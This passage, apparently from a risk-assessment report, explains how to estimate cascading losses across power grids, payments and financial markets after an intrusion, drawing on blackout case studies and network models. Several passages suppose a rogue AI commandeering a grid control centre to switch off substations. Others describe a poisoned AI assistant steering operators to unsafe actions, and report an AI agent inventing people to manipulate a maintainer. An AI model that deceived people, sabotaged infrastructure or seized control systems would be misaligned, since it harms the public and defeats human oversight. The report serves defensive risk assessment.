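Doubling the coefficients makes the knock-on losses about five times as large, raising their total from 11.7 to 59.1 percentage points, not counting the original 30%. They more than double because losses travel in loops. A loss that goes from fuel to electricity and back passes through two links, so its strength is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. Doubling both links raises that to 0.32, four times as much, and the strength of longer loops increases by an even larger factor.

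The estimate also becomes less reliable when sectors depend heavily on each other. If every coefficient in the original example is 10% too low, the true fuel loss is 33.7% rather than 32.9%. With the coefficients doubled, the same 10% error moves the fuel loss from 51.6% to 63.5%. At two and a half times the original coefficients, the equation gives an impossible fuel loss of 111%. An assessor can conclude from such a result that the sectors could shut each other down, but not how much they would lose before that happened.

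### What the linear model leaves out

The coefficients usually come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose tables cover transactions across the whole American economy. According to Haimes, the method assumes that production equals consumption and that an industry's purchases from others are proportional to its output. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the model is a straightforward application of standard input-output analysis, though potentially a very relevant one. If they are right, the model also shares the weaknesses of standard input-output analysis.

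For this scenario, the worst weakness is probably that spending is a poor measure of need. A bank spends little on electricity compared with its income, but it can't operate without any. A filling station pays a small fee for each card sale, but if the card system fails, it can sell only to people carrying cash. Coefficients based on spending would understate both links. The assessor can correct them using the dependency map, but this means replacing published data with judgement.

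The equation also ignores time. It gives the same answer whether fuel is short for two hours or two months. The power station in the map has ten days of fuel, so its coefficient ought to be zero for ten days and then jump, perhaps close to 1. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) lists the lack of time among the model's severe limitations, along with its failure to account for redundancy, such as a second power line or a spare pump. The model also leaves out substitution. When the pipeline stops, some fuel will travel by lorry instead. Economists use general equilibrium models to include such substitution.

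Finally, damage in the model is proportional to the initial loss, so a 60% loss of fuel does exactly twice the damage of a 30% loss. Real equipment often keeps working through a small shortage but fails completely in a larger one. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) gives each link a different coefficient for each range of inoperability. This is more realistic, but the assessor has to estimate several numbers per link instead of one. The basic model tends to overstate the damage from a short incident, because stocks and spare capacity absorb the shock. It can also badly understate the damage when a cheap service is essential.

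### Why two dependent networks can collapse abruptly

Another kind of model tests whether a system stays connected when parts of it fail. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each power station depends on one particular computer, which depends on that station in turn. The links within each network are random. *Nature* published the work in 2010, with Italy's 2003 blackout as its illustration.

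A node (a station or a computer) works only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to the main connected cluster of its own network, and its partner in the other network must be working. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The power network breaks up. Stations cut off from its main cluster stop working, even though nothing has damaged them.
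3. The partners of those stations fail, which breaks up the computer network. Computers cut off from its main cluster stop as well.
4. Their partner stations fail, the power network breaks up further, and the process repeats until no more nodes drop out or none are left.

The mathematics shows why the end is sudden. Let k be the average number of links per node within a network, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and S the share still working at the end. In a single random network, a node is still working if it survived the initial failure and has at least one link to the working cluster. The chance of having no such link is e^(−kS), so

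S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

With two dependent networks, a node needs a link to the working cluster in both, and the bracket is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

When S is small, the bracket is roughly kS, so the equation for one network becomes S ≈ pkS. A very small S can satisfy this when pk is close to 1, so the working cluster can shrink smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k. For two networks, the right-hand side is roughly pk²S², which is far smaller than S when S is small. A small cluster can't sustain itself because few of its nodes have the links they need in both networks, so the system keeps either a large working cluster or none. Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at p = 2.4554/k, and the share still working just before the collapse at 1.2564/k.

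With an average of four links per node (k = 4), a single network keeps a working cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed. Two dependent networks collapse once the initial failure exceeds 38.6% of nodes. Just below that threshold, 31.4% of nodes still work, compared with about 54% in a single network with the same initial damage.

The collapse can also appear to be stopping before it is complete. If 38% of the nodes fail at the start, the cascade stops with about 37% still working. If 40% fail, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36%. By the eighth round, the loss per round is down to about 1.4 percentage points, and the system might seem to be settling at 30%. The losses then grow again, and the last working nodes fail in the fifteenth round.

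Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, stop protecting against random failures when two networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs resists such failures well, but in an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

These thresholds are exact only for infinitely large networks, and no real grid has random links. For an assessor, the useful result is that damage may not be proportional to the attack. If two systems depend on each other node by node, an attack slightly larger than one they survived could stop both.

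### What happened in Italy

At 3:01 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a Swiss power line touched a tree, causing a fault. A second Swiss line tripped 20 minutes later, and almost at once Italy lost all its lines to the rest of Europe, according to *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003*, an early statement by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) explains that without its imports, Italy was using more electricity than it was generating, so the frequency of the supply fell. Automatic equipment disconnected customers to restore the balance, but not enough of them, and the whole system went down.

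The participants disagreed about the cause of Italy's blackout. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, said that UCTE's interim report had identified only the trigger. According to SFOE, the Swiss coordinator had immediately asked Italy to reduce an excess load of about 300 MW, but the Italian operator reacted too slowly. SFOE said the underlying problem was a lack of binding rules for electricity trading. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found a common pattern in the blackouts it studied, including Italy's. A fairly trivial event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other problems, such as out-of-service equipment.

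These accounts fit the Buldyrev model poorly, because the electrical failure alone is enough to explain how far the blackout spread, without computers shutting down power stations. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) points out that communication failures reportedly hampered the effort to restore power, so they prolonged the blackout rather than widening it. This matters for the loss estimate because a longer blackout drains the batteries and diesel of those already without power, whereas a wider one cuts off more people.

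### When a connection protects

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, reached a different result by modelling load instead of connection. In their model, an overloaded node sheds its load onto its neighbours, which may then become overloaded too. In simulations of two identical networks, some links between them helped because each network could absorb the other's excess load. The chance of a large cascade in one network fell by about 70% as the share of its nodes linked to the other network rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%. With more links than that, the chance rose again because load could more easily return from the other network.

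Adding links also had drawbacks. Each new link made small cascades more common, and the largest cascades across the two networks combined grew larger because the new links added capacity and therefore load. The best number of links also differed between networks of unequal capacity. In one simulation, the network with less capacity did best when about 5% of its nodes had links to the other network, while the network with more capacity did best at about 30%. If the two networks belong to different countries, any number of links they agree on will be less than ideal for at least one country.

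Brummitt and colleagues tested the model on maps of two connected grids in the southeastern United States, but acknowledge that its load does not obey the laws of electric current. When a power line fails, its current moves at once to every parallel path, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. A model in which failures spread only between neighbours will miss such distant failures.

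Korkali and colleagues therefore simulated the current itself, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They added a communication network that lets a control centre see overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines fail. They then disabled 5% of the nodes at random and measured how often the grid could still serve at least half of its normal demand. They tried three versions:

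- If losing communications immediately shut down the power equipment at the same place, more connections made the grid more fragile, as in the Buldyrev model.
- If communications had perfect backup power, more connections always made the grid stronger.
- If communications became likelier to fail as the local power loss grew, more connections still always helped, though by less.

The researchers consider the first version unrealistic because grid operators design their systems to avoid it and most communication nodes have batteries. They got the best result with either no connections or as many as possible, whereas Brummitt and colleagues found an ideal number in between.

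The network models therefore differ largely on whether a substation keeps running when it loses contact with the control room, which an assessor can check. If it does, the grid operator in the four-country scenario can lose sight of part of its network without any customer losing power. The danger is that staff may then notice the next ordinary fault too late to contain it; in Italy, they had about 20 minutes to do so.

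These models all start with random failures, whereas an attacker can choose its targets. The control centre in Korkali's model also sends only helpful commands. The finding that more connections are better still applies if an attacker disables the control network, but it could reverse if a rogue AI took control of the centre, because every extra connection would give the AI another substation to switch off.

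### Dependencies created by shared AI models

Many maps of critical infrastructure predate operators' use of AI models. In the survey *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's science agency CSIRO argue that this use creates links that older maps omit. Two electricity companies with no shared lines or staff may both rely on the same model, cloud provider or source of updates. If someone tampers with the shared component, both are exposed at once. Operators can't yet list these links fully because the tools for making inventories of AI components are immature.

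In the survey's main hypothetical example, a company that runs a transmission grid uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant consults engineering manuals, incident records and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, or with an update to the model. During a busy period, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. The action adds stress to neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, so staff take longer to work out what has gone wrong.

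To cover this example, a dependency map would need to add at least the model, the documents it consults and the operator's reliance on its advice. The attacker doesn't have to break into the grid's control system, because the operator carries out the harmful action. Batteries and spare lines would be little help, since all the equipment works as designed.

A rogue assistant could produce the same chain of events without an outside attacker, although the survey does not examine that case. If a model starts to misbehave, its developer may also have to switch it off for everyone. Operators that rely on it would then all lose it at the same time, perhaps during an attack. The map should therefore record how long each service can run without its AI model, as it does for electricity.

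It is uncertain how much weight to give these links. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 with failures spreading between systems. They describe the evidence on spread as sparse and hard to validate. For now, an assessor has good reason to include shared AI models in a dependency map but little basis for choosing a coefficient for them.

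### Choosing a model and testing it

The choice of method depends on what the assessor needs to know. For the first few days, the dependency map with its survival times may be enough, since it shows which services run out of something they need and in what order. The inoperability model suits disruptions that last weeks and affect whole sectors, as long as the knock-on losses stay small. Predicting which grid lines would overload requires a model that calculates electric current. The Buldyrev model is best used only where failures in two systems stop each other node by node. Even then, it is better for warning about thresholds than for estimating losses.

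A fair test of a model on a past event gives it the first failure and whatever people knew beforehand, then compares its output with what failed next, in what order and for how long. The University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications* says that the inoperability model can evaluate the effects of the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Using the model on these events would test it only if someone compared the results with losses measured in another way.

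Italy's blackout is a useful test because its course is well documented. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) treats the half-hour from 3:00 to 3:30 separately from the restoration of power, so an assessor can check a model's predictions of spread and duration separately. A coupled network model that predicts a nationwide blackout would still be wrong if it has computers shutting down the power stations. The inoperability model has to take the loss of electricity as its starting point, so it can't be tested on the collapse, but it could be tested on what the loss of power then did to other sectors.

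Modellers can use the CrowdStrike outage to test whether the map lists shared suppliers. It also shows the limits of coefficients based on spending, since airlines lost hundreds of times as much per dollar of revenue as manufacturers did. The tests should also include faults that stayed small, because a model that predicts a national blackout from every fallen tree would pass a test based on Italy's blackout, even though almost all such faults stay small.

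A model that passes has still been tested only against accidents. To represent a rogue AI, the assessor should run the model again with failures placed where they do the most damage, in several systems at once, and with some repairs reversed after a day. Since nobody knows the coefficients exactly, the assessor should do each run with both a high and a low set. In the three-sector example, the same attack on fuel cuts the electricity sector's output by 7% with one set and 23% with the other.

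## Estimating the damage to financial markets

Share prices can fall even when every service on a dependency map works normally, because prices depend on what investors believe and how much borrowed money they have to repay. The inoperability model covers neither factor, so to estimate a market loss, an assessor has to work out how an intrusion would affect prices, and then whether it would force anyone to sell assets to repay debts.

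An intrusion can affect prices in four ways. It can give investors false information, halt an exchange or a clearing house (a company that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees that each gets paid), block payments between banks, or make people doubt the records of who owns and owes what. Real events show the effects of false news and halted trading. The best evidence on blocked payments is a simulation, and the best evidence on doubtful records is a ransomware attack in which no records are reported to have been falsified.

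### False information

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index by about $136 billion. AP and the White House denied the story, and prices returned to their earlier level a few minutes later.

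The lie was easy to check because many reporters work at the White House. A false report that a bank had lost its customers' records would take longer to disprove, because the bank itself might need days to find out. Such a report would also have been easy to believe in November 2026. Son Dakika's *Dünyanın dört bir yanında banka hesaplarına siber saldırı! Milyonlarca dolar çalındı* (2026) describes unauthorised withdrawals from hundreds of accounts in Taiwan, attacks on 37 financial institutions in South Korea and a claimed $133 million attack in France. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) lists disruptions at US banks, airlines and hospitals in the middle of the month. Some were attacks, others were caused by software bugs or failed maintenance, and nobody had identified a common campaign behind them.

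No published account describes a rogue AI misleading investors. But in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, one agent invented several people to win over a software maintainer, so AI systems can already make up sources without being told to.

### Halted trading

CME Group runs the largest US futures exchanges, where traders agree now on the price of something they will exchange later. On the evening of 27 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on its exchanges in contracts on shares, government bonds, currencies and oil for more than ten hours. CME did not switch to its backup site because it at first expected the interruption to be short. Markets did not crash, and US shares rose slightly the next day.

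The timing limited the damage, because it was Thanksgiving night and the next day's session was short and quiet. A trading halt mainly hurts people who need to trade at a particular moment, such as an investor who wants to limit losses on shares by selling index futures. If the futures market is closed, that investor has to wait or sell the shares instead. Few people were in that position over the holiday, but many would be during a sell-off. A human attacker could wait for a sell-off, and a rogue AI with no interest in markets could cause a halt during one by chance.

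Exchanges also halt trading deliberately, using circuit breakers meant to calm the market. Traders know when these halts will end, but if an attack stops trading, they may not know whether the exchange will reopen in an hour or a week, or whether their earlier trades still count.

### Blocked payments

In *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) assumed that an attack on a bank had succeeded and worked out what would follow, an approach they call a pre-mortem. They studied Fedwire, the system US banks use to send each other large payments. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* points out that the data for this kind of work are not normally public, but the three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and could use records of actual payments.

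In the study's main scenario, the attacked bank can receive money for a day but cannot send any. This harms other banks because each relies on incoming payments to cover its outgoing ones. Suppose a bank starts the day with 10, expects 50 from the attacked bank and owes 45 to others. If the 50 never arrives, it is 35 short. Meanwhile, the attacked bank accumulates money it would normally pass on. The study counts another bank as impaired if its reserves end the day unusually far below their normal level.

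Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the knock-on effects of an attack on any one of the five busiest banks would impair an average of 31% of the network, and considerably more on some days. An earlier version of their study put the average at 38%. Both figures describe the first stage, before other banks react. If those banks hold back their own payments to protect their reserves, the payments that banks fail to make could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP.

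That last figure does not measure economic loss, because the same dollar can pass through several banks in a day and a payment that arrives a day late may do little harm. The damage depends on how many of the late payments were debt repayments, since a firm that misses one can lose access to credit.

The study also includes a reverse stress test, which starts from a given amount of damage and looks for attacks that would cause it. Eisenbach and colleagues found that attacks on groups of small banks could also impair a significant part of the network, and that outside suppliers connect banks that have few other ties. This may be the more realistic danger from a rogue AI, because the most likely first victims are poorly monitored organisations that share a supplier. The 31% figure, by contrast, assumes a successful attack on one of the country's best-defended banks. The Federal Reserve could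 limit that damage by lending to banks that run short of cash.

The payment processor in the four-country scenario handles card payments, so its failure would hurt shops before it hurt banks. Few countries could easily replace card payments. In a survey of 25 central banks, 92% said that payments without a network connection were unavailable or limited in their countries (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). More than 70% thought that a complete 24-hour outage of core payment systems would pose a critical or significant threat to financial stability, according to Báo Mới's *Các ngân hàng trung ương lo ngại tấn công mạng*. One of the survey's two publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, sells payment technology, so it has a commercial interest in the survey report's recommendation to develop offline digital money, though this does not make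 the central banks' answers wrong.

### Doubt about the records

On 8 November 2023, ransomware hit the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The broker settles trades in US government bonds for other firms. It lost access to its main systems, trading partners cut their connections to it, and staff sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Reuters reported at the time that the broker temporarily owed $9 billion, many times its own capital, to BNY Mellon, which settles most such trades. ICBC put more money into the broker, and the broker paid the debt.

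The bond market kept working. An auction of 30-year US government bonds went badly the next day, and some traders blamed the attack, but investors had other reasons to be cautious about long-term bonds that autumn. The $9 billion debt is more important evidence, because it shows that a firm that was solvent in the morning could become unable to pay what it owed even though its investments had not lost value. The firm survived because its parent company was rich and willing to pay. An assessor cannot assume that the trading firm in the scenario has such a parent.

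ICBC's partners had to ask whether its computers were safe. If an intruder had been changing entries in its accounts for weeks, they would also have had to ask whether the accounts were accurate, which is much harder to determine. During an ordinary outage, creditors know what a firm owes them and can wait. If the accounts may be false, a lender can't tell whether a borrower still owns the bonds it has pledged, so the cautious choice is to stop lending. Bare-metal recovery, which rebuilds services on clean machines, would not show which version of the accounts was right.

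### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 2010 shows how a market can fall steeply without an attack or important news. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, reconstructed the sequence of events in a joint report that September.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company that Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, values it at $4.1 billion and says that one this large would usually take five hours.

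Under the 9% rule, the program's own sales led it to sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought the first contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster (CNNMoney, 2010). But the higher volume did not mean that there were more buyers. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

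At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the sale program kept running until 2:51, as prices rose. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the fall by itself, since the same program caused no such fall once there were enough buyers.

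The worst of the crash in ordinary shares came after 2:45. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were right. With so few firms trading, the only remaining offers for some shares were placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and some sales went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. FOW reports that more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The Dow Jones index, which had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

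Prices recovered after the 2010 flash crash because buyers still had their money, their computers worked, and their data turned out to be correct. The companies whose shares they were buying were also worth about as much as an hour earlier. A cyberattack could remove some of these conditions. Firms that stayed out of the market for a few minutes in 2010 while they checked their data might stay out for days if they found false entries.

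The single large sale in the regulators' account may not fully explain the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. His case does not change the explanation for the recovery.

### How forced selling feeds on itself

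Investors who have borrowed money often have to keep selling because prices have fallen, though nobody had to in 2010. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) explains how falling prices and shrinking credit can make each other worse.

A fund holds assets worth 100. It borrowed 90 of this, so its equity is 10 and its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 10. It has to keep its leverage at 10. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98, the debt is still 90 and the equity is down to 8. With leverage of 10, equity of 8 allows assets of only 80, so the fund has to sell assets worth 18.

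Suppose that each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%. Selling 18 units then lowers it by another 0.9%, which takes 0.72 off the fund's remaining 80. Each 1 of lost equity reduces the assets the fund can hold by 10. The price fall accounts for 1 of those 10, and the fund has to sell the other 9. It therefore sells another 6.5, then 2.1, then 0.7. After a few more rounds, the sales are too small to matter and the price has fallen by about 3.4% in total, 1.4 points more than the original 2%, because of forced selling.

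Whether the spiral dies out depends on how much larger or smaller each sale is than the one before:

next sale ÷ this sale = (leverage − 1) × assets still held × price fall per unit sold

After the first sale, this is 9 × 80 × 0.0005, or 0.36. A value below 1 means the sales are shrinking. The price fall per unit sold is the least certain number in the formula, and the table shows what happens when it changes.

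| | 0.05% per unit sold | 0.15% per unit sold | 0.3% per unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second sale | 6.5 | 19.4 | 38.9 |
| Third sale | 2.1 | 15.3 | None, because the fund is insolvent |
| Total price fall | 3.4% | About 12% | At least 19% |

At 0.15%, the second sale is larger than the first. Later sales shrink only because the fund has so little left. At 0.3%, the second sale lowers the price enough to wipe out the fund's equity. Its lenders then own the remaining assets, and if they sell them too, the price will fall further.

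More funds with the same holdings would have a similar effect. At the original 0.05% per unit, three identical funds would together sell 54 in the first round and 58 in the second, and the total fall would again be about 12%. Lower leverage would make the fall much smaller. A single fund with leverage of 5 would first sell only 8, and the total fall would be about 2.5%.

Lenders can also worsen the spiral by tightening their terms. If they respond to the 2% fall by cutting the fund's permitted leverage from 10 to 8, its first sale is 34 instead of 18. They would have good reason to do this during an attack, because they might be unable to value the fund's collateral.

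The example leaves out bargain hunters, who buy when prices look too low and can stop the spiral early. It also treats the effect of each sale on the price as fixed, but that effect depends on how fast the seller sells and who is there to buy. The $4.1 billion order in 2010 would probably have done much less harm if the seller had spread it over five hours. In the four-country scenario, the securities trading firm's absence as a buyer may matter more than its own losses, because each forced sale by other firms would lower prices further if there were fewer buyers.

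### What the IMF warned of in 2026

In April 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the typical direct loss from a cyberattack at around $0.5 million, and extreme losses at $2.5 billion or more. It said that no cyber incident had yet been systemic, meaning harmful to the financial system as a whole, but it was more worried two years later.

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) argues that the danger is increasingly that institutions will fail together from a common cause. Banks use much of the same software, cloud services and payment networks. Advanced AI models make it faster and cheaper to find flaws, so attackers are more likely to find weaknesses in several widely used systems at once. If many institutions fail together, the IMF expects a loss of confidence, blocked payments, shortages of cash and possibly fire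 sales. The article adds that finance shares digital infrastructure with energy, so one flaw could affect both the markets and the energy systems in the four-country scenario.

The article gave two reasons why the risk was still limited. The most capable models were not widely available, and the closed, specialised software that banks use was harder to attack than open-source programs. It predicted that both protections would weaken quickly. The first had already weakened by autumn, when criminals were running the ARTEX hacking tool on commercial models, some of them with stolen credentials. There is less evidence about whether banks' software has become easier to attack, because most of the published tests and attacks involve ordinary company networks rather than the systems that settle trades.

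*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note from June (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), warns that attack and defence at machine speed could move too fast for people to respond. It also says that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk adequately. This is probably because a bank pays for its own security but does not bear all the losses its failure would cause elsewhere. If so, banks will tend to spend less on security than would be best for the financial system.

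The IMF's October report named cyberattacks as one of three main risks, alongside a fall in AI-related shares and a sharp rise in government bond yields. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the report's evidence. In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw so soon that the provider had almost no time to fix it, more than double the share in 2021. This figure covers software in general, so it supports the claim that attackers have become faster but does not measure how often they get into banks.

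The report also found that under a severe stress scenario, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would fall below regulatory capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier. An attack that coincided with a downturn would therefore hit a weaker banking system than it would have a year before, although the stress scenario itself is not a cyberattack. Pension funds and insurers also rely more on the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to sell at the same time, like the three identical funds. More reassuringly, hedge funds had recently reduced some of their short-term borrowing without causing turmoil in the markets that provide it, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

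The October report is more cautious than some of the headlines about it. According to the report, as quoted in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026), these risks do not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, but could if financial weaknesses amplify them. The IMF articles explain how an attack could become a crisis, but they do not estimate its probability or the likely fall in prices.

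### Would an attack cause a lasting crash?

Past attacks offer little evidence that a successful intrusion leads to a lasting crash. The most severe recent test was the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, at the end of October 2026. Researchers blamed North Korean hackers. It was probably the largest financial theft ever, and it was more than twice the $2.5 billion that the IMF had used to describe an extreme loss. Helsinki Times' *Binance loses $6.3 billion in record crypto hack linked to North Korea* reports that Bitcoin fell to its lowest price in six weeks and that Binance suspended withdrawals.

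Customers had reason to withdraw their money when the exchange reopened, but they took out only $3.6 billion, according to The Week's *Binance hack*, or about 2% of the $162.8 billion that Binance had reported holding for customers in 2025. Binance had promised to cover the theft from its own funds and said it had already replaced around 90% of the money. The theft was therefore very costly for Binance but did not cause a wider funding crisis. An exchange without $6 billion to spare might have had to refuse withdrawals, and its customers might then have sold other assets to raise cash.

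About a week later, US shares lost far more without any attack. The Standard's *Global stocks crumble on AI worries* (2026) reports that a single day's fall took $3 trillion off the companies in the S&P 500. Investors feared tighter regulation after the midterm elections and doubted whether spending on AI would pay off. South Korea's main index then fell by more than 8%, triggering a 20-minute halt. A denial restored prices in 2013, but no statement could dispel these worries because they were about future profits. Observers might have blamed an attack that week for losses that would have happened anyway, so an assessor has to compare any fall with what markets were already doing.

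A fall in prices can also last if a disruption forces borrowers to sell assets to repay their loans. Many trading firms borrow overnight against their bonds and renew the loans each morning. If an attack ends by the afternoon, the lenders can check a firm's records and renew as usual. If it lasts until morning, or if nobody can tell whether the records are right, the lenders may ask for their money back, and the firm then has to sell what it can that day. The length of a disruption therefore matters mostly in relation to when debts fall due. CME's ten-hour outage did little visible damage, whereas ICBC's broker quickly had $9 billion to pay.

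Central banks exist partly to prevent this kind of crisis. They can lend to a sound firm that is short of cash so that it does not have to sell assets. But they normally lend against collateral, so they need to know what the firm owns. An attack that made the firm's records unreliable would create the need for a rescue and also hinder it. Governments may also have less money to help. Vamvakidis and Wu say that high public debt and borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room to support the economy after a shock than they had in the past.

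In the four-country scenario, a reasonable range for the first-day fall is from 1%, as in 2013, to about 9%, as in 2010, if the trading firm and the payment processor recover by evening with records that others trust. Most of that loss would probably reverse. A lasting crash should be estimated separately, as a severe case. That requires knowing how much the trading firm borrows overnight and how many other firms hold the same assets. The fire-sale calculation is a better guide to this case than any past attack, but only if it assumes that each sale lowers prices by more than usual, because some of the usual buyers would be offline.

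## Estimating losses of electricity and fuel

A trading firm's loss can depend on one deadline, such as the morning when its overnight loans fall due. Energy losses build up hour by hour for as long as supply is short, so an assessor can measure them as

loss = share of normal supply missing × time

A region that loses all its electricity for 10 hours has lost 10 hours of normal supply, and so has a region that loses a fifth of its electricity for 50 hours. If the share lost changes over time, the assessor calculates the loss for each hour and adds up the results.

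A wrong guess about how long an outage lasts can distort an estimate far more than a wrong guess about the share of supply lost, because the share can't exceed 100% and the duration has no upper limit. Past outages have lasted from about an hour to more than a week, and some equipment takes years to replace.

### How a grid cascade proceeds

Grids store little electricity, so generators have to match demand from second to second. When they produce too little, the frequency of the current falls. Voltage also has to stay within limits everywhere on the grid. Automatic switches called relays disconnect a line or generator when its readings suggest a fault or a risk of damage. A cascade usually goes like this:

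1. A line or generator fails, perhaps because of lightning or a broken part, and a relay disconnects it.
2. If it was a line, its current moves at once to other lines. If it was a generator, the frequency falls until other plants produce more. Either loss can also change the voltage.
3. Some of the remaining equipment is now outside its limits, so relays disconnect that too.
4. Each disconnection puts more strain on the rest. The process ends when supply matches demand in the parts still running, or when those parts go dark as well.

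Operators can try to prevent this by load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to reduce demand. Some relays do it automatically.

A cascade can therefore spread even when every relay works as designed. Relays also keep most blackouts short, because equipment that disconnects in time is usually undamaged and operators can switch it back on.

### The North American blackout of 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power failed across an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose control room alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the system mostly went on collecting accurate data, but the operators relied on alarms to point out problems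 and had no warning that the alarms had failed. The company's IT staff knew that servers were crashing and restarted one at 3:08, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. When outsiders telephoned about problems on FirstEnergy's lines, the operators discounted the calls because their own out-of-date information showed nothing wrong.

From 3:05 p.m., several of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. By about 3:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout. Nobody did this, and it might already have been too late. At 4:06, another main line disconnected because a relay responded to the line's heavy current and low voltage as if there were a fault. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generators had stopped. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand,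 about 41 times the 1,500 MW.

The alarm failure alone would not have caused anyone to lose power. Voltages were already low that afternoon, important generators were out of service, and trees near the power lines needed cutting. The grid operator in the four-country scenario would also be most at risk on a day when its grid was already strained.

According to the task force, people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. An AI attacker's speed would make little difference at that stage, because relays can already disconnect a line in less than a tenth of a second. It would matter more in a period like the hour and a half before the cascade, when FirstEnergy's staff still had time to notice the problem.

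The blackout stopped spreading partly because electrical disturbances weaken with distance and dense networks of high-voltage lines can absorb them. Most of New England kept its power because it separated from the failing grid and generated enough electricity to meet its own demand. Power took four days to return in some parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

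### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to roughly 55 million people, lost all their power, though not because of an attack. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises an investigation for Europe's association of grid operators, describes a combination of technical causes, including power oscillations and poor voltage control. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected, leaving less equipment to hold the voltage down. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds.

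Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that automatic load shedding started in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was excessive voltage. Cutting off customers helps when a grid is short of power, but it also tends to raise the voltage. An assessor therefore can't assume that load shedding will stop every kind of cascade.

Restoration began ten minutes after the blackout, when a substation in northern Spain received power from France. Hydroelectric plants and the link with Morocco also helped, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the EU's energy regulators. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts to restart generators without outside power failed, and that Portugal's transmission grid was back by 12:22 a.m.

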